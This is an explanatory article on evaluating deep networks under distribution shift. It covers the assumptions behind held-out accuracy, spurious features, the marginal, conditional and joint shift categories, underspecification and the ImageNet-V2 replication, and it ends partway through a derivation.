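# Testing deep networks under distribution shift: what held-out accuracy misses and how to find the features at fault

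## What a held-out test measures and what it assumes

A deep network is a computer model built from many layers of simple numerical operations. It turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in the photograph. The output depends on a large set of internal numbers, the network's parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the outputs match the right answers, called labels, on a collection of examples. To find out how often the trained network will be right on inputs from outside that collection, developers usually keep some labelled examples out of training and run the network on them. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy.

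Distribution shift is a difference between a network's training data and the data it receives later. A network with excellent held-out accuracy can do badly after such a shift, and a network that beats another on held-out data can do worse than it in use. Both can happen even when the held-out test was carried out correctly, because the test estimates one particular quantity under assumptions that a shift breaks.

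### Training, validation and test sets

Developers commonly shuffle their data and split it into training, validation and test sets. They fit the network's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to choose between candidates, such as a small network and a large one, or a short training run and a long one. They leave the test set untouched until the end and publish the accuracy they measure on it. They need this separate set because the candidate that scores best out of many on the validation set was probably helped by luck, which makes its validation score a little too high.

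Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function assigns each prediction a number for how wrong it is, and ERM looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training data. Testing uses a similar average on other data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the logic. For a model f and n test examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the empirical error is

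R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the error measure. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, accuracy is simply 1 − R̂(f). The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over an endless supply of examples from one fixed distribution. A distribution here is a full account of how probable each combination of input and label is.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which held-out accuracy is a sound estimate of expected accuracy on new data from the same distribution. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. The test examples must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). There must also be enough test examples. "Independent" means that drawing one example does not change the chances for the next, which fails if ten X-rays come from the same patient. "Identically distributed"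 means that every example comes from the same distribution, which fails if half the X-rays come from a hospital with different equipment.

Sample size is the easiest condition to satisfy. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall within 0.6 points of the true accuracy. Ten times as many images would reduce that margin to about 0.2 points, but the margin still wouldn't account for a change of distribution. It describes only the gap between R̂(f) and R(f), and R(f) is defined on the distribution the test images came from.

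A random split draws the test set from the same distribution as the training set. Every example has the same chance of landing in the test set, so the two sets resemble each other whatever the data are like. If all the photographs in a dataset come from one city, so do the test photographs. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that data are not shuffled in nature, and they use handwritten digits as an example. The original NIST images came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, a benchmark derived from those images, shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. This made the two sets more alike but discarded the information about how the data change from one writer to another.

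Whether a random split is appropriate therefore depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models of tabular data, illustrates this with two analysts who hold the same records of card transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. Her future inputs come from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random split suits her even though the transactions are not independent. She needs only exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples leaves their joint probability unchanged. Bob wants to block new frauds as they happen, so he needs to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would overstate the performance of any model that exploits information from the future.

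Researchers can also check the "identically distributed" condition directly by training a second classifier to tell two sets of data apart. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference, though another classifier might. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) applies this check to a public collection of children's chest X-rays. It measures AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random image from one set above a random image from the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.542 for a training and validation split that the researchers made themselves, and 0.697 between the training pool and the collection's official test set. The official test set is therefore already mildly shifted. The researchers could not establish why, because the published records omit how the images were acquired and selected.

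### Relevant and irrelevant features

Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when their distribution, P(X, Y), differs from that of the training data. Such differences arise easily. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of recommender systems that learn from users in the United States and then serve other countries, and image classifiers that learn from photographs and then receive paintings. No model can cope with test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, as the survey also notes, so a question about shift is useful only if it specifies what changes and what stays the same.

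We can divide the features of an input into relevant ones, which determine the label, and irrelevant ones, which do not, even if they correlate with it in the data. For a cat's breed, the coat and its pattern are relevant, while the background and whether the cat is jumping or asleep are irrelevant. An irrelevant feature can still be an excellent predictor of the label. In a thought experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues use, most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A network can do well on these pictures by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach.

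Real data contain such features too. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, visible in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, and so did the frequency of pneumonia. In the children's X-rays above, properties of the image files alone were nearly enough to predict the diagnosis within the training pool, but they failed to predict it on the official test set.

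Such an association is usually called a spurious correlation, but researchers use "spurious" in several senses. In statistics it means non-causal, so that two things go together by coincidence or because a third thing causes both. Bell and Wang found that very few of the 65 machine-learning papers in their first round of analysis relied on a causal definition. More often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was something a human would not use, or did harm when used. Arjovsky and colleagues give an intuitive version of the definition based on new data, calling a correlation spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

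These criteria can conflict. Bell and Wang note that the range of the tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Relying on an irrelevant feature is therefore a risk only if the feature can change independently of the label. As long as their relationship holds, relying on the feature may even help. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that spurious correlations can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

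### Two rules for coloured digits

Suppose each image shows a handwritten digit in red or green, and the task is to assign one of two equally common labels. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and in the training data its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. On held-out data, a model that uses only colour scores 90%, while one that uses only shape scores 75%.

Anyone who chooses by held-out accuracy will pick the colour rule, which is the correct choice for this distribution. If the two features' errors are independent, no combination of colour and shape can beat colour alone. Colour is right and shape wrong in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of images, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%, so colour is right three times out of four when the two disagree.

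If colour agrees with the label a fraction t of the time at test, and shape agrees with it as often as before, the colour rule scores t and the shape rule still scores 75%.

| Agreement of colour with label at test (t) | Colour rule | Shape rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (as in training) | 90% | 75% | Colour |
| 0.80 | 80% | 75% | Colour |
| 0.75 | 75% | 75% | Tie |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% | Shape |
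| 0.10 | 10% | 75% | Shape |

The ranking reverses once t falls below 0.75. At t = 0.1, where most of the colours are paired with the opposite label, the rule that scored higher on the held-out test is right on one image in ten.

The example above uses the proportions of the original two-label Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which gives the 75%. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one batch of training data and 90% in the other, and the example uses the 90% figure. In the test data, colour agreed with the label 10% of the time.

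They also trained real networks on these images. One trained by ERM reached 87.4% on the training batches and 17.1% on the test batch, close to what the colour rule would score. Following colour gives 85% on the two training batches together if they are of equal size. The extra 2.4 points probably reflect memorised training labels, which is the reason for holding data out. Another network, trained on greyscale versions so that it could not use colour, scored 73.5% on the training batches and 73.0% on the test batch.

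### Two separate claims

The example shows two easily confused problems with held-out accuracy. It can misestimate a model's accuracy under shift, and it can rank models in the wrong order. At t = 0.8 only the first problem occurs. The held-out score overstates the colour rule's accuracy by ten points, but the colour rule is still the better choice. In general, if model A leads model B by g points on held-out data, the order reverses only when the shift lowers A's accuracy by over g points more than it lowers B's. Here g is 15. A shift that lowered every model's accuracy by thirty points would make the held-out scores poor forecasts but leave the ranking unchanged.

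The difference matters in practice because a developer choosing among several models may need only their ranking. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that accuracies on image benchmarks do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that the ranking of the models carries over surprisingly well. On that view, the first complaint is sound and the second is largely mistaken, at least for the popular image classifiers of the 2010s.

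*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) compares 112 configurations of a sensor-based classifier under three ways of splitting the data: at random, across devices and across subjects. Median macro precision (the share of a class's predictions that are correct, averaged over the classes) was 0.992 under the random split, 0.797 across devices and 0.532 across subjects. The ranking of the configurations also changed. The random-split ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the cross-device ranking and 0.30 with the cross-subject ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The cross-device and cross-subject rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, so general noise in the rankings can hardly explain the two low correlations. The paper therefore reports the random-split result only as an upper bound on achievable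 precision.

Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, combine the two complaints and trace both to irrelevant features. They examine the "ID test" (for "in-distribution"), which uses a random portion of the training data set aside for testing. They observe that most work relies on it because collecting and labelling data from actual use is slow and expensive. They ask what the problems of the ID test are, why it fails to reflect performance in practical use, and how developers can evaluate that performance with the data they already have. To answer these questions, they deliberately produce shifts by changing how common an irrelevant feature is, how it correlates with the label, or both.

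## Three kinds of shift and how to build a test set for each

Producing a shift on purpose requires deciding what to change and what to hold fixed. Hu and colleagues calculate that, under three assumptions about the relevant features R, the irrelevant features Z and the label Y, only two quantities can differ between training and test data.

### Deriving the three categories

Their assumptions are these:

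- P(R, Y) is the same in training and test data. If all Ragdoll cats have blue eyes in one set, they have blue eyes in the other.
- R and Z are independent once the label is known, so P(R, Z | Y) = P(R | Y) P(Z | Y). Among pictures of cats, the background gives no information about the coat.
- P(Y) is the same in both sets, so cats make up the same share of each.

The assumption about P(Y) is redundant. P(Y) is the sum of P(R, Y) over all values of R, so fixing P(R, Y) fixes it too.

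The definition of conditional probability gives P(R, Z, Y) = P(Y) P(R, Z | Y), and independence turns this into P(Y) P(R | Y) P(Z | Y). Since P(Y) P(R | Y) is P(R, Y), and P(Z | Y) is P(Z, Y) / P(Y), the result is

P(R, Z, Y) = P(R, Y) P(Z, Y) / P(Y).

Only P(Z, Y) is free to change on the right-hand side. It has two factors:

P(Z, Y) = P(Z) P(Y | Z).

P(Z) is how common each value of the irrelevant feature is, and P(Y | Z) is how the labels are distributed among examples with a given value. A marginal shift changes only P(Z), a conditional shift changes only P(Y | Z), and a joint shift changes both.

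### Cats and dogs on four backgrounds

Hu and colleagues illustrate the categories with a classifier for cats and dogs photographed in a cage, at home, on grass or on snow. The species is the label and the background is Z. The table shows image counts for each category as cats / dogs, with 800 training images and 800 test images, half of them cats.

| Shift | Set | In cage | At home | On grass | On snow |
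|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Training | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Marginal | Test | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 |
| Conditional | Training | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 | 0 / 200 | 0 / 200 |
| Conditional | Test | 0 / 200 | 0 / 200 | 200 / 0 | 200 / 0 |
| Joint | Training | 300 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 300 | 0 / 0 |
| Joint | Test | 50 / 150 | 100 / 100 | 150 / 50 | 100 / 100 |

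Under the marginal shift, the background never predicts the species, but the training set contains no grass or snow. Under the conditional shift, each background makes up a quarter of both sets, but the animals swap backgrounds between training and test. A rule that uses only the background is therefore right on every training image and wrong on every test image. Under the joint shift, cage pictures fall from half of the training images to a quarter of the test images, and the share of cats among them falls from three quarters to one quarter.

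To build these sets, a developer needs a pool of images labeled with both species and background. The developer sorts them into eight groups, one per combination, and draws the required number at random from each group without using any image twice. The scarcest group limits how large the sets can be. A pool of 200 images per group is enough for the marginal pair or the conditional pair, but the joint pair needs 350 cats in cages and 350 dogs on grass. The developer should also hold out some images from each group in the training set, say 40 of every 200, to compare held-out accuracy with OOD accuracy.

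The same procedure works on real-world data if someone has recorded where each example came from. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) applies it to Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, and FMoW, which contains satellite images. The researchers made source and label perfectly correlated in training by keeping only examples with one label from one source and examples with the other label from another source. The drawback is that this discards all the other examples.

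### Faces and coloured digits

Hu and colleagues built their test sets from two image collections, one of which, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, each annotated with 40 attributes. They used gender as the label and hair colour as the irrelevant feature, and selected 1,200 faces for each combination of two genders and four hair colours (black, blond, brown and grey), or 9,600 in total. For the marginal shift, they trained networks on the black-haired and blond faces and tested them on the brown-haired and grey-haired ones. In their example of a conditional shift, the test data reverses the pairing of gender and hair colour found in the training data. They describe their marginal and conditional shifts as extreme and their joint shift as less so.

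Equal groups of 1,200 have to be constructed deliberately. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) built another set from CelebA, using all 1,748 of the blond men in it. They swapped the roles of the two features, making hair colour the label and gender the irrelevant feature. Women make up 96% and 92% of the blond faces in their two batches of training data, and 50% in the test data. Men and women are equally common in both the training and test data, so this is a pure conditional shift in Hu and colleagues' sense.

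Ye and colleagues built a similar set from NICO, a collection of photographs sorted by context, with animals and vehicles as the labels. Snow, forest, beach and grass each make up a quarter of both the training and test images. In one training batch, 10 of the 410 snow pictures show animals, compared with 90 of the 100 in the test set.

For their other dataset, Hu and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red, yellow, green or blue. Each colour covers a quarter of the images of every digit before the split into training and test data. The dataset is called Colored MNIST, like the two-colour, two-label set of Arjovsky and colleagues, but the task is to recognise all ten digits. Hu and colleagues report roughly 7,500 images per colour, or 30,000 in total. This is half of MNIST's 60,000 training images, so they may have counted only one side of an equal split.

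In the original version, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The new version has four colours and ten digits, so a rule based only on colour can predict at most four digits and is right on at most about 40% of images, however strong the correlation. Several networks reached about 98% held-out accuracy on the marginal set, where colour carries no information about the digit, so shape is almost always sufficient. The new version therefore cannot contain the original's 25% of flipped labels, and a network trained on it could ignore colour with almost no loss of accuracy.

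### Where the scheme runs into trouble

P(Y | Z) is undefined for a background that never occurs. In the marginal training set above, the share of cats among the grass pictures is 0 divided by 0, so nobody can check from the counts whether it "remains unchanged" at test. If the test set contained only cats on grass and dogs on snow, the shift could be marginal or joint, and we couldn't tell which from the training data.

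A cleaner marginal shift keeps every background in both sets. The training set could have 180 cats and 180 dogs in cages, the same numbers at home, and 20 of each animal on grass and on snow, with the proportions reversed in the test set. P(Y | Z) is then defined and equal to one half for every background in both sets. This design tests the network on backgrounds that were rare in training rather than absent from it.

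Fixing P(Y) limits which marginal shifts are possible, because P(Y) is the average of P(Y | Z) over the values of Z, weighted by P(Z). Suppose cats make up 90% of cage pictures and 10% of grass pictures. If the training set contains equal numbers of cage and grass pictures, half of its animals are cats. If cage pictures rise to 80% at test while P(Y | Z) stays the same, the share of cats becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which violates the assumption that P(Y) is fixed. A pure marginal shift is impossible with two backgrounds that differ in their share of cats. With more backgrounds, a few are possible, such as moving pictures between two backgrounds that have the same share of cats. P(Z) can change freely only when Z does not predict the label in training, as in Hu and colleagues' marginal sets.

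Ye and colleagues also assume equal label frequencies, and they point out that reweighting the examples can restore that balance. In the example above, giving cats less weight until they make up half of the test set would lower their share of the cage pictures from 90% to 76%, which would turn the marginal shift into a joint one.

Other shifts fall outside the scheme. A disease may be more common in a new hospital, or doctors may change the criteria they use to diagnose it. A change in criteria changes the label rule, which is often called concept drift, and Hu and colleagues explicitly set it aside. Their assumption about P(R, Y) also excludes changes in the relevant features, such as dog breeds missing from the training data.

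Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail in photographs. Long-haired dogs probably appear on snow more often than short-haired ones, and snow hides paws. In CelebA, grey-haired people tend to be older, and age changes the face. A network that does worse on grey-haired people may be reacting to hair colour, wrinkles or both, so the drop in accuracy doesn't isolate its reliance on hair colour. A developer with age annotations could compare ages across hair colours within each gender and draw samples matched on age. Coloured digits avoid the problem if a program assigns colours at random among images of the same digit.

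### How other researchers divide up shifts

Several groups arrived at similar categories. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describe each image by a label and a set of other attributes, which correspond to Z. The table matches their terms, and those of *OoD-Bench*, to Hu and colleagues' categories.

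| What changes | Hu and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common the values of Z seen in training are | Marginal shift | Not measured | Low-data drift | Attribute imbalance |
| Values of Z absent from training appear | Marginal shift | Diversity shift | Unseen data shift | Attribute generalisation |
| How Z goes with the label | Conditional shift | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation |
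| How common the labels are | Excluded | Excluded | No category of its own | Class imbalance |

All four schemes treat a change in how Z is associated with the label as a distinct kind of shift. They differ on marginal shift, where Hu and colleagues group rare values and new values together.

Wiles and colleagues come closest to Hu and colleagues' derivation. They write the label frequencies as P(Y) = Σ P(Y | Z) P(Z), summed over the values of Z, and note that spurious correlation changes P(Y | Z), while low-data drift and unseen data shift change P(Z). They treat unseen data shift as a special case of low-data drift and require at least two values of Z in training so that a network has some chance of learning to ignore the feature.

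The main assumption is weaker than conditional independence. It is only that images with the same label and attributes have the same distribution in training and test data. Cats on snow may look different from cats at home, as long as the distribution of cats on snow is the same in both sets. Random sampling within each group guarantees this.

They also test on data in which every combination of attributes is equally common, whereas Hu and colleagues may reverse a correlation. This choice greatly affects how far accuracy drops. After training on the conditional set in the table of cats and dogs, a rule that uses only the background scores 0% on the reversed test set and 50% on a balanced one.

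#### Measuring diversity and correlation shift

Ye and colleagues define a number for each of their two kinds of shift. Let p stand for training probabilities and q for test probabilities. For features with separate values, such as backgrounds, their definitions amount to

D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values z found in only one of the two sets, and

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, where the outer sum covers values z found in both sets and the inner sum covers the labels y.

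Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. D_cor uses only shared values, so it never involves the undefined P(Y | Z). For the cats and dogs, the marginal pair has a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0, and the conditional pair has the reverse. The joint pair has a diversity shift of 0.25 and a correlation shift of about 0.35. The cleaner marginal pair, in which each background was either common or rare, scores 0 on both measures even though its backgrounds change from 90% indoors to 90% outdoors, so a developer who relied on these two numbers would miss that shift.

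The features that change are usually unrecorded, so Ye and colleagues find them by machine:

1. They train a network on images and labels to tell whether each example came from the training data or the test data. This forces the network to extract features whose relationship with the label differs between the two.
2. They estimate how densely the examples from each source fill the space of extracted features.
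3. They treat regions where one of the densities is almost zero as diversity shift, and compare the labels in the remaining regions to get the correlation shift.

They checked the method on two-colour digits, where they could set the correlation shift. The colour–label correlation was 0.1 in the training data and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 in the test data, and the estimated correlation shifts were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. If those settings are the share of digits whose colour agrees with the label, the formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so the estimates are in the right order but somewhat low. MMD, a general measure of distance between two collections of data, stayed between 0.00 and 0.01 throughout.

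On the existing benchmark PACS, the method estimated a diversity shift of 0.81 and a correlation shift of 0.00. Networks in PACS train on some visual styles, such as photographs and cartoons, and must then recognise objects in another, such as sketches. Some other estimates are less steady. The diversity estimate for Camelyon17 was 1.07, above the theoretical maximum, with a standard error of 0.80. ImageNet-V2 is a newer test set for the photograph benchmark ImageNet, and people can hardly tell its images from the originals. Its estimated correlation shift was 0.49, but ten images per class is few for estimating a distribution.

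#### Separating label frequencies from attributes

Yang and colleagues bring label frequencies back in. They rewrite the probability of a label given an image as

P(Y | R, Z) = [P(R | Y) / P(R)] × [P(Z | Y, R) / P(Z | R)] × P(Y).

They assume the factor for R is stable, so a shift can act through the factor for Z or through P(Y). R and Z need not be independent. If Z gives no information about the label, the middle factor equals 1 and Z should not affect the prediction. Yet average accuracy fell by ten points on Hu and colleagues' marginal set of faces, where hair colour does not help predict gender. The best possible prediction for the training distribution would not have used hair colour, so the cause must be how the networks learn.

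Yang and colleagues measure attribute imbalance and class imbalance by how evenly the attributes and labels are spread. For spurious correlation they use normalised mutual information, 2I(Z; Y) / (H(Z) + H(Y)), where I is the information that Z and Y share and H is the uncertainty in each. They interpret a value of 1 as perfect correlation. But in the conditional training set of cats and dogs, the background determines the species and the measure is only 0.67, because H is larger for the four backgrounds than for the two species. Values are therefore hard to compare between features with different numbers of categories.

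Half of the 12 datasets in their survey contain two or three kinds of shift. Waterbirds, a standard test of whether networks classify birds by their backgrounds, combines spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

#### Covariate shift and concept shift

An older way of classifying shifts considers the whole input X rather than its irrelevant part. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, while in concept shift P(Y | X) changes. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) relates the two classifications by describing diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and correlation shift as caused by a hidden variable that influences both the label and some of the features.

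A conditional shift is also a concept shift, meaning that it changes P(Y | X), only when R leaves the label uncertain. This is the case in the original Colored MNIST, where the best prediction depends on colour as well as R. When R determines the label, as a digit's shape nearly does, an image's correct label stays the same however the colours change, so all three of Hu and colleagues' shifts are covariate shifts. Their objection that covariate shift is too narrow a description therefore holds only when R leaves the label uncertain.

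In *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) defined measures based on this older division. They measure covariate shift as the largest gap, over all pairs of models, between the two models' disagreement on training inputs and their disagreement on test inputs. They measure concept shift as how often the training data's labelling rule disagrees with the test data's. They compute this on both sets of inputs and report the smaller and the larger value. For PACS they found a covariate shift of 0.325 and concept shifts of 0.434 and 0.537. For their own collection, NICO++, they found a covariate shift of 0.338 and concept shifts of 0.152 and 0.192.

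The concept shift for PACS is suspiciously high, since a dog is labelled "dog" in both sketches and photographs. Zhang and colleagues could not observe the labelling rules, so they used networks trained on each set as substitutes. A network trained on photographs will often fail on sketches, and the measure counts this failure as a change in the rule. It would also count failures that occur because a network had learned to classify by background.

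This weakens their conclusion that older benchmarks such as PACS limit what any method can achieve. They infer it from a proof that test error is at least the larger concept shift minus both the covariate shift and the training error. The proof concerns the true labelling rules, and their estimates do not establish how far those rules differ.

NICO++ is useful for building test sets, whether or not one accepts the measurements. It contains about 232,400 photographs in 80 categories. All the categories share ten contexts, such as grass and water, and most pairings of a category with a shared context have at least 200 images. A developer can fill in a table of counts like the one above directly from the dataset.

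### What the categories predict

If the categories mark real differences, methods that help with one kind of shift should not automatically help with another. Ye and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with 15 algorithms designed for shifted data, using four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. Three algorithms beat ERM overall on the diversity-shift datasets and two on the correlation-shift datasets, but none did so on both. The evidence for correlation shift is limited, because both algorithms beat ERM only on Colored MNIST, not on CelebA or NICO.

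Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models and found a similar pattern. Existing algorithms improved worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the group where a model does worst) under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance, and results got worse under attribute generalisation.

Two shifts of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. Wiles and colleagues tested this on dSprites, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, by leaving some values of the irrelevant feature out of training. Every method generalised perfectly to new shapes when the label was colour, but not to new colours when the label was shape.

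## How far one model's held-out score carries over

Hu and colleagues trained six networks on each of their CelebA training sets and five on each of their Colored MNIST training sets. They measured each network's accuracy on held-out images and on the matching OOD test set. The table gives the averages.

| Dataset | Shift | Held-out accuracy | OOD accuracy | Fall in points | Drop as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
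| CelebA | Marginal | 97.85% | 87.81% | 10.04 | 10.26% |
| CelebA | Conditional | 99.13% | 28.34% | 70.79 | 71.41% |
| CelebA | Joint | 96.96% | 67.65% | 29.31 | 30.23% |
| Colored MNIST | Marginal | 93.88% | 37.90% | 55.98 | 59.63% |
| Colored MNIST | Conditional | 97.64% | 0.28% | 97.36 | 99.71% |
| Colored MNIST | Joint | 96.65% | 20.87% | 75.78 | 78.41% |

The printed drop is the fall in accuracy divided by held-out accuracy, or (ID − OOD) / ID. Under the marginal shift on CelebA, the ResNet18 network lost 12.04 points, going from 96.68% to 84.64%, for a printed drop of 12.45%. The two figures are close only because held-out accuracy is near 100%. A model that fell from 60% to 45% would lose 15 points, but its printed drop would be 25%.

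Held-out accuracy did not predict the largest drops under distribution shift. On both datasets, average held-out accuracy was highest in the conditional setting, where the networks did worst after the shift. Relying on an irrelevant feature that predicts the label can raise the held-out score, as with the two rules for coloured digits.

Some of the networks did worse than chance. Half of the CelebA faces are of women, so guessing would average 50%, but the networks averaged 28.34% under the conditional shift. They must have extracted real information from the photographs and associated it with the wrong labels, since reversing every answer would have given 71.66% accuracy. On the digits, accuracy was 0.28%, against the 10% expected from guessing. If the CelebA test set completely reversed the pairing of gender and hair colour, a rule based only on hair colour would have scored 0%, so the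 networks probably made some use of the face as well.

However, a score above chance doesn't show that a model is unaffected by the shift. On CelebA, the networks stayed above 50% under the joint shift but lost 29 points of accuracy.

Hu and colleagues conclude that different kinds of shift do different amounts of harm. Their table can't quite establish this, because they made the marginal and conditional shifts extreme and the joint shift milder. That is probably why the joint shift did less damage than the conditional one, although it changes more. They also report one figure per network, without repeated training runs. Under the joint shift on the digits, ResNet18 scored 7.00% and SqueezeNet1.0 scored 32.28%, but it's unclear how much of that gap comes from the networks' designs and how much from luck in training.

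### Models that are equal only on held-out data

How a model behaves on data unlike its held-out set can depend a good deal on luck in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out performance. These models may behave differently on other data, and the held-out test gives no reason to prefer one over another.

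A standard model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. In it, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. With time in days, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair leads to a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second to a peak of under 5%.

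Every network that did well on the original Colored MNIST's held-out data should have relied on colour, so that dataset was not underspecified in this way. But on Hu and colleagues' marginal set of faces, a network that ignored hair colour could have matched the held-out accuracy of one that used it.

To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details of training such as the network's starting parameters. Their accuracy on the standard test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The researchers then tested all 50 on artificially corrupted versions of the same images. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so one copy could easily score 17% and another 22%. Standard accuracy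 was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the corrupted images, and the confidence intervals for these correlations all included zero.

They also studied a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting parameters for the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The AUC for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones varied more between the copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The stress test had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so some extra variation was expected, but the gap was still unlikely to be chance after allowing for the difference in sample size (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras, meaning that their stated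 probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well, but their calibration clearly differed on the new camera.

Underspecification explains why models with equal held-out scores differ under shift better than it explains why they all get worse. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the 50 copies of ResNet-50 averaged 25.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Nearly all of the loss was common to every copy. The 0.2 points may understate the possible variation, because changing the seed produces only some of the models that a recipe could, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, but it is much smaller than the fall of about 50 points.

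A stress test's results apply only to the model tested. A developer who retrains with the same recipe should run the stress test again, even if the new model has the same held-out accuracy.

### A second test set for ImageNet

The shifts above were deliberate, but Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new test set, ImageNet-V2, by collecting 10,000 images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the original images, and following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tested did worse on the new set, generally by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

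They split the difference between a model's error on the old test set S and on the new test set S′ into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

L(D) and L(D′) are the expected errors on the distributions behind the two sets. The first bracket measures how far researchers had fitted their models to the old test images by reusing them for years. The second measures the difference between the distributions, and the third is sampling error in the new set. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence. Overfitting to the old images was also unlikely to explain the drop, because it should have hurt later models most, and those lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. The remaining explanation was the difference between the distributions.

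The likeliest difference was in how people had selected the images. Both projects showed candidate images to paid online workers and asked which ones contained a given object. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, all correctly labelled:

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
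|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A seemingly minor data-cleaning choice changed accuracy by 14 points. But the 11.8-point drop on the matched set, which should have been about as easy as the original, remained unexplained.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the accuracy drop on the new ImageNet test set to noise in how its images were matched to the originals. Recht and colleagues had matched them on selection frequency, the share of workers who pick an image as an example of its label, which they estimated from about ten workers per image. Suppose that seven out of ten workers pick a certain image. If it comes from the unfiltered Flickr pool, where most images are poor examples, its true frequency is probably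 below 0.7. An original ImageNet image with the same score comes from a better pool, so its score is less likely to be too high. Matching on these scores therefore lets in new images that are harder to classify than their scores indicate.

In a simplified model of this process, Engstrom and colleagues represent the selection frequencies in the unfiltered pool by a Beta(α, β) distribution and those in ImageNet by Beta(α + 1, β). With n workers per image, the matched set turns out to be a mixture:

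n / (n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × unfiltered pool.

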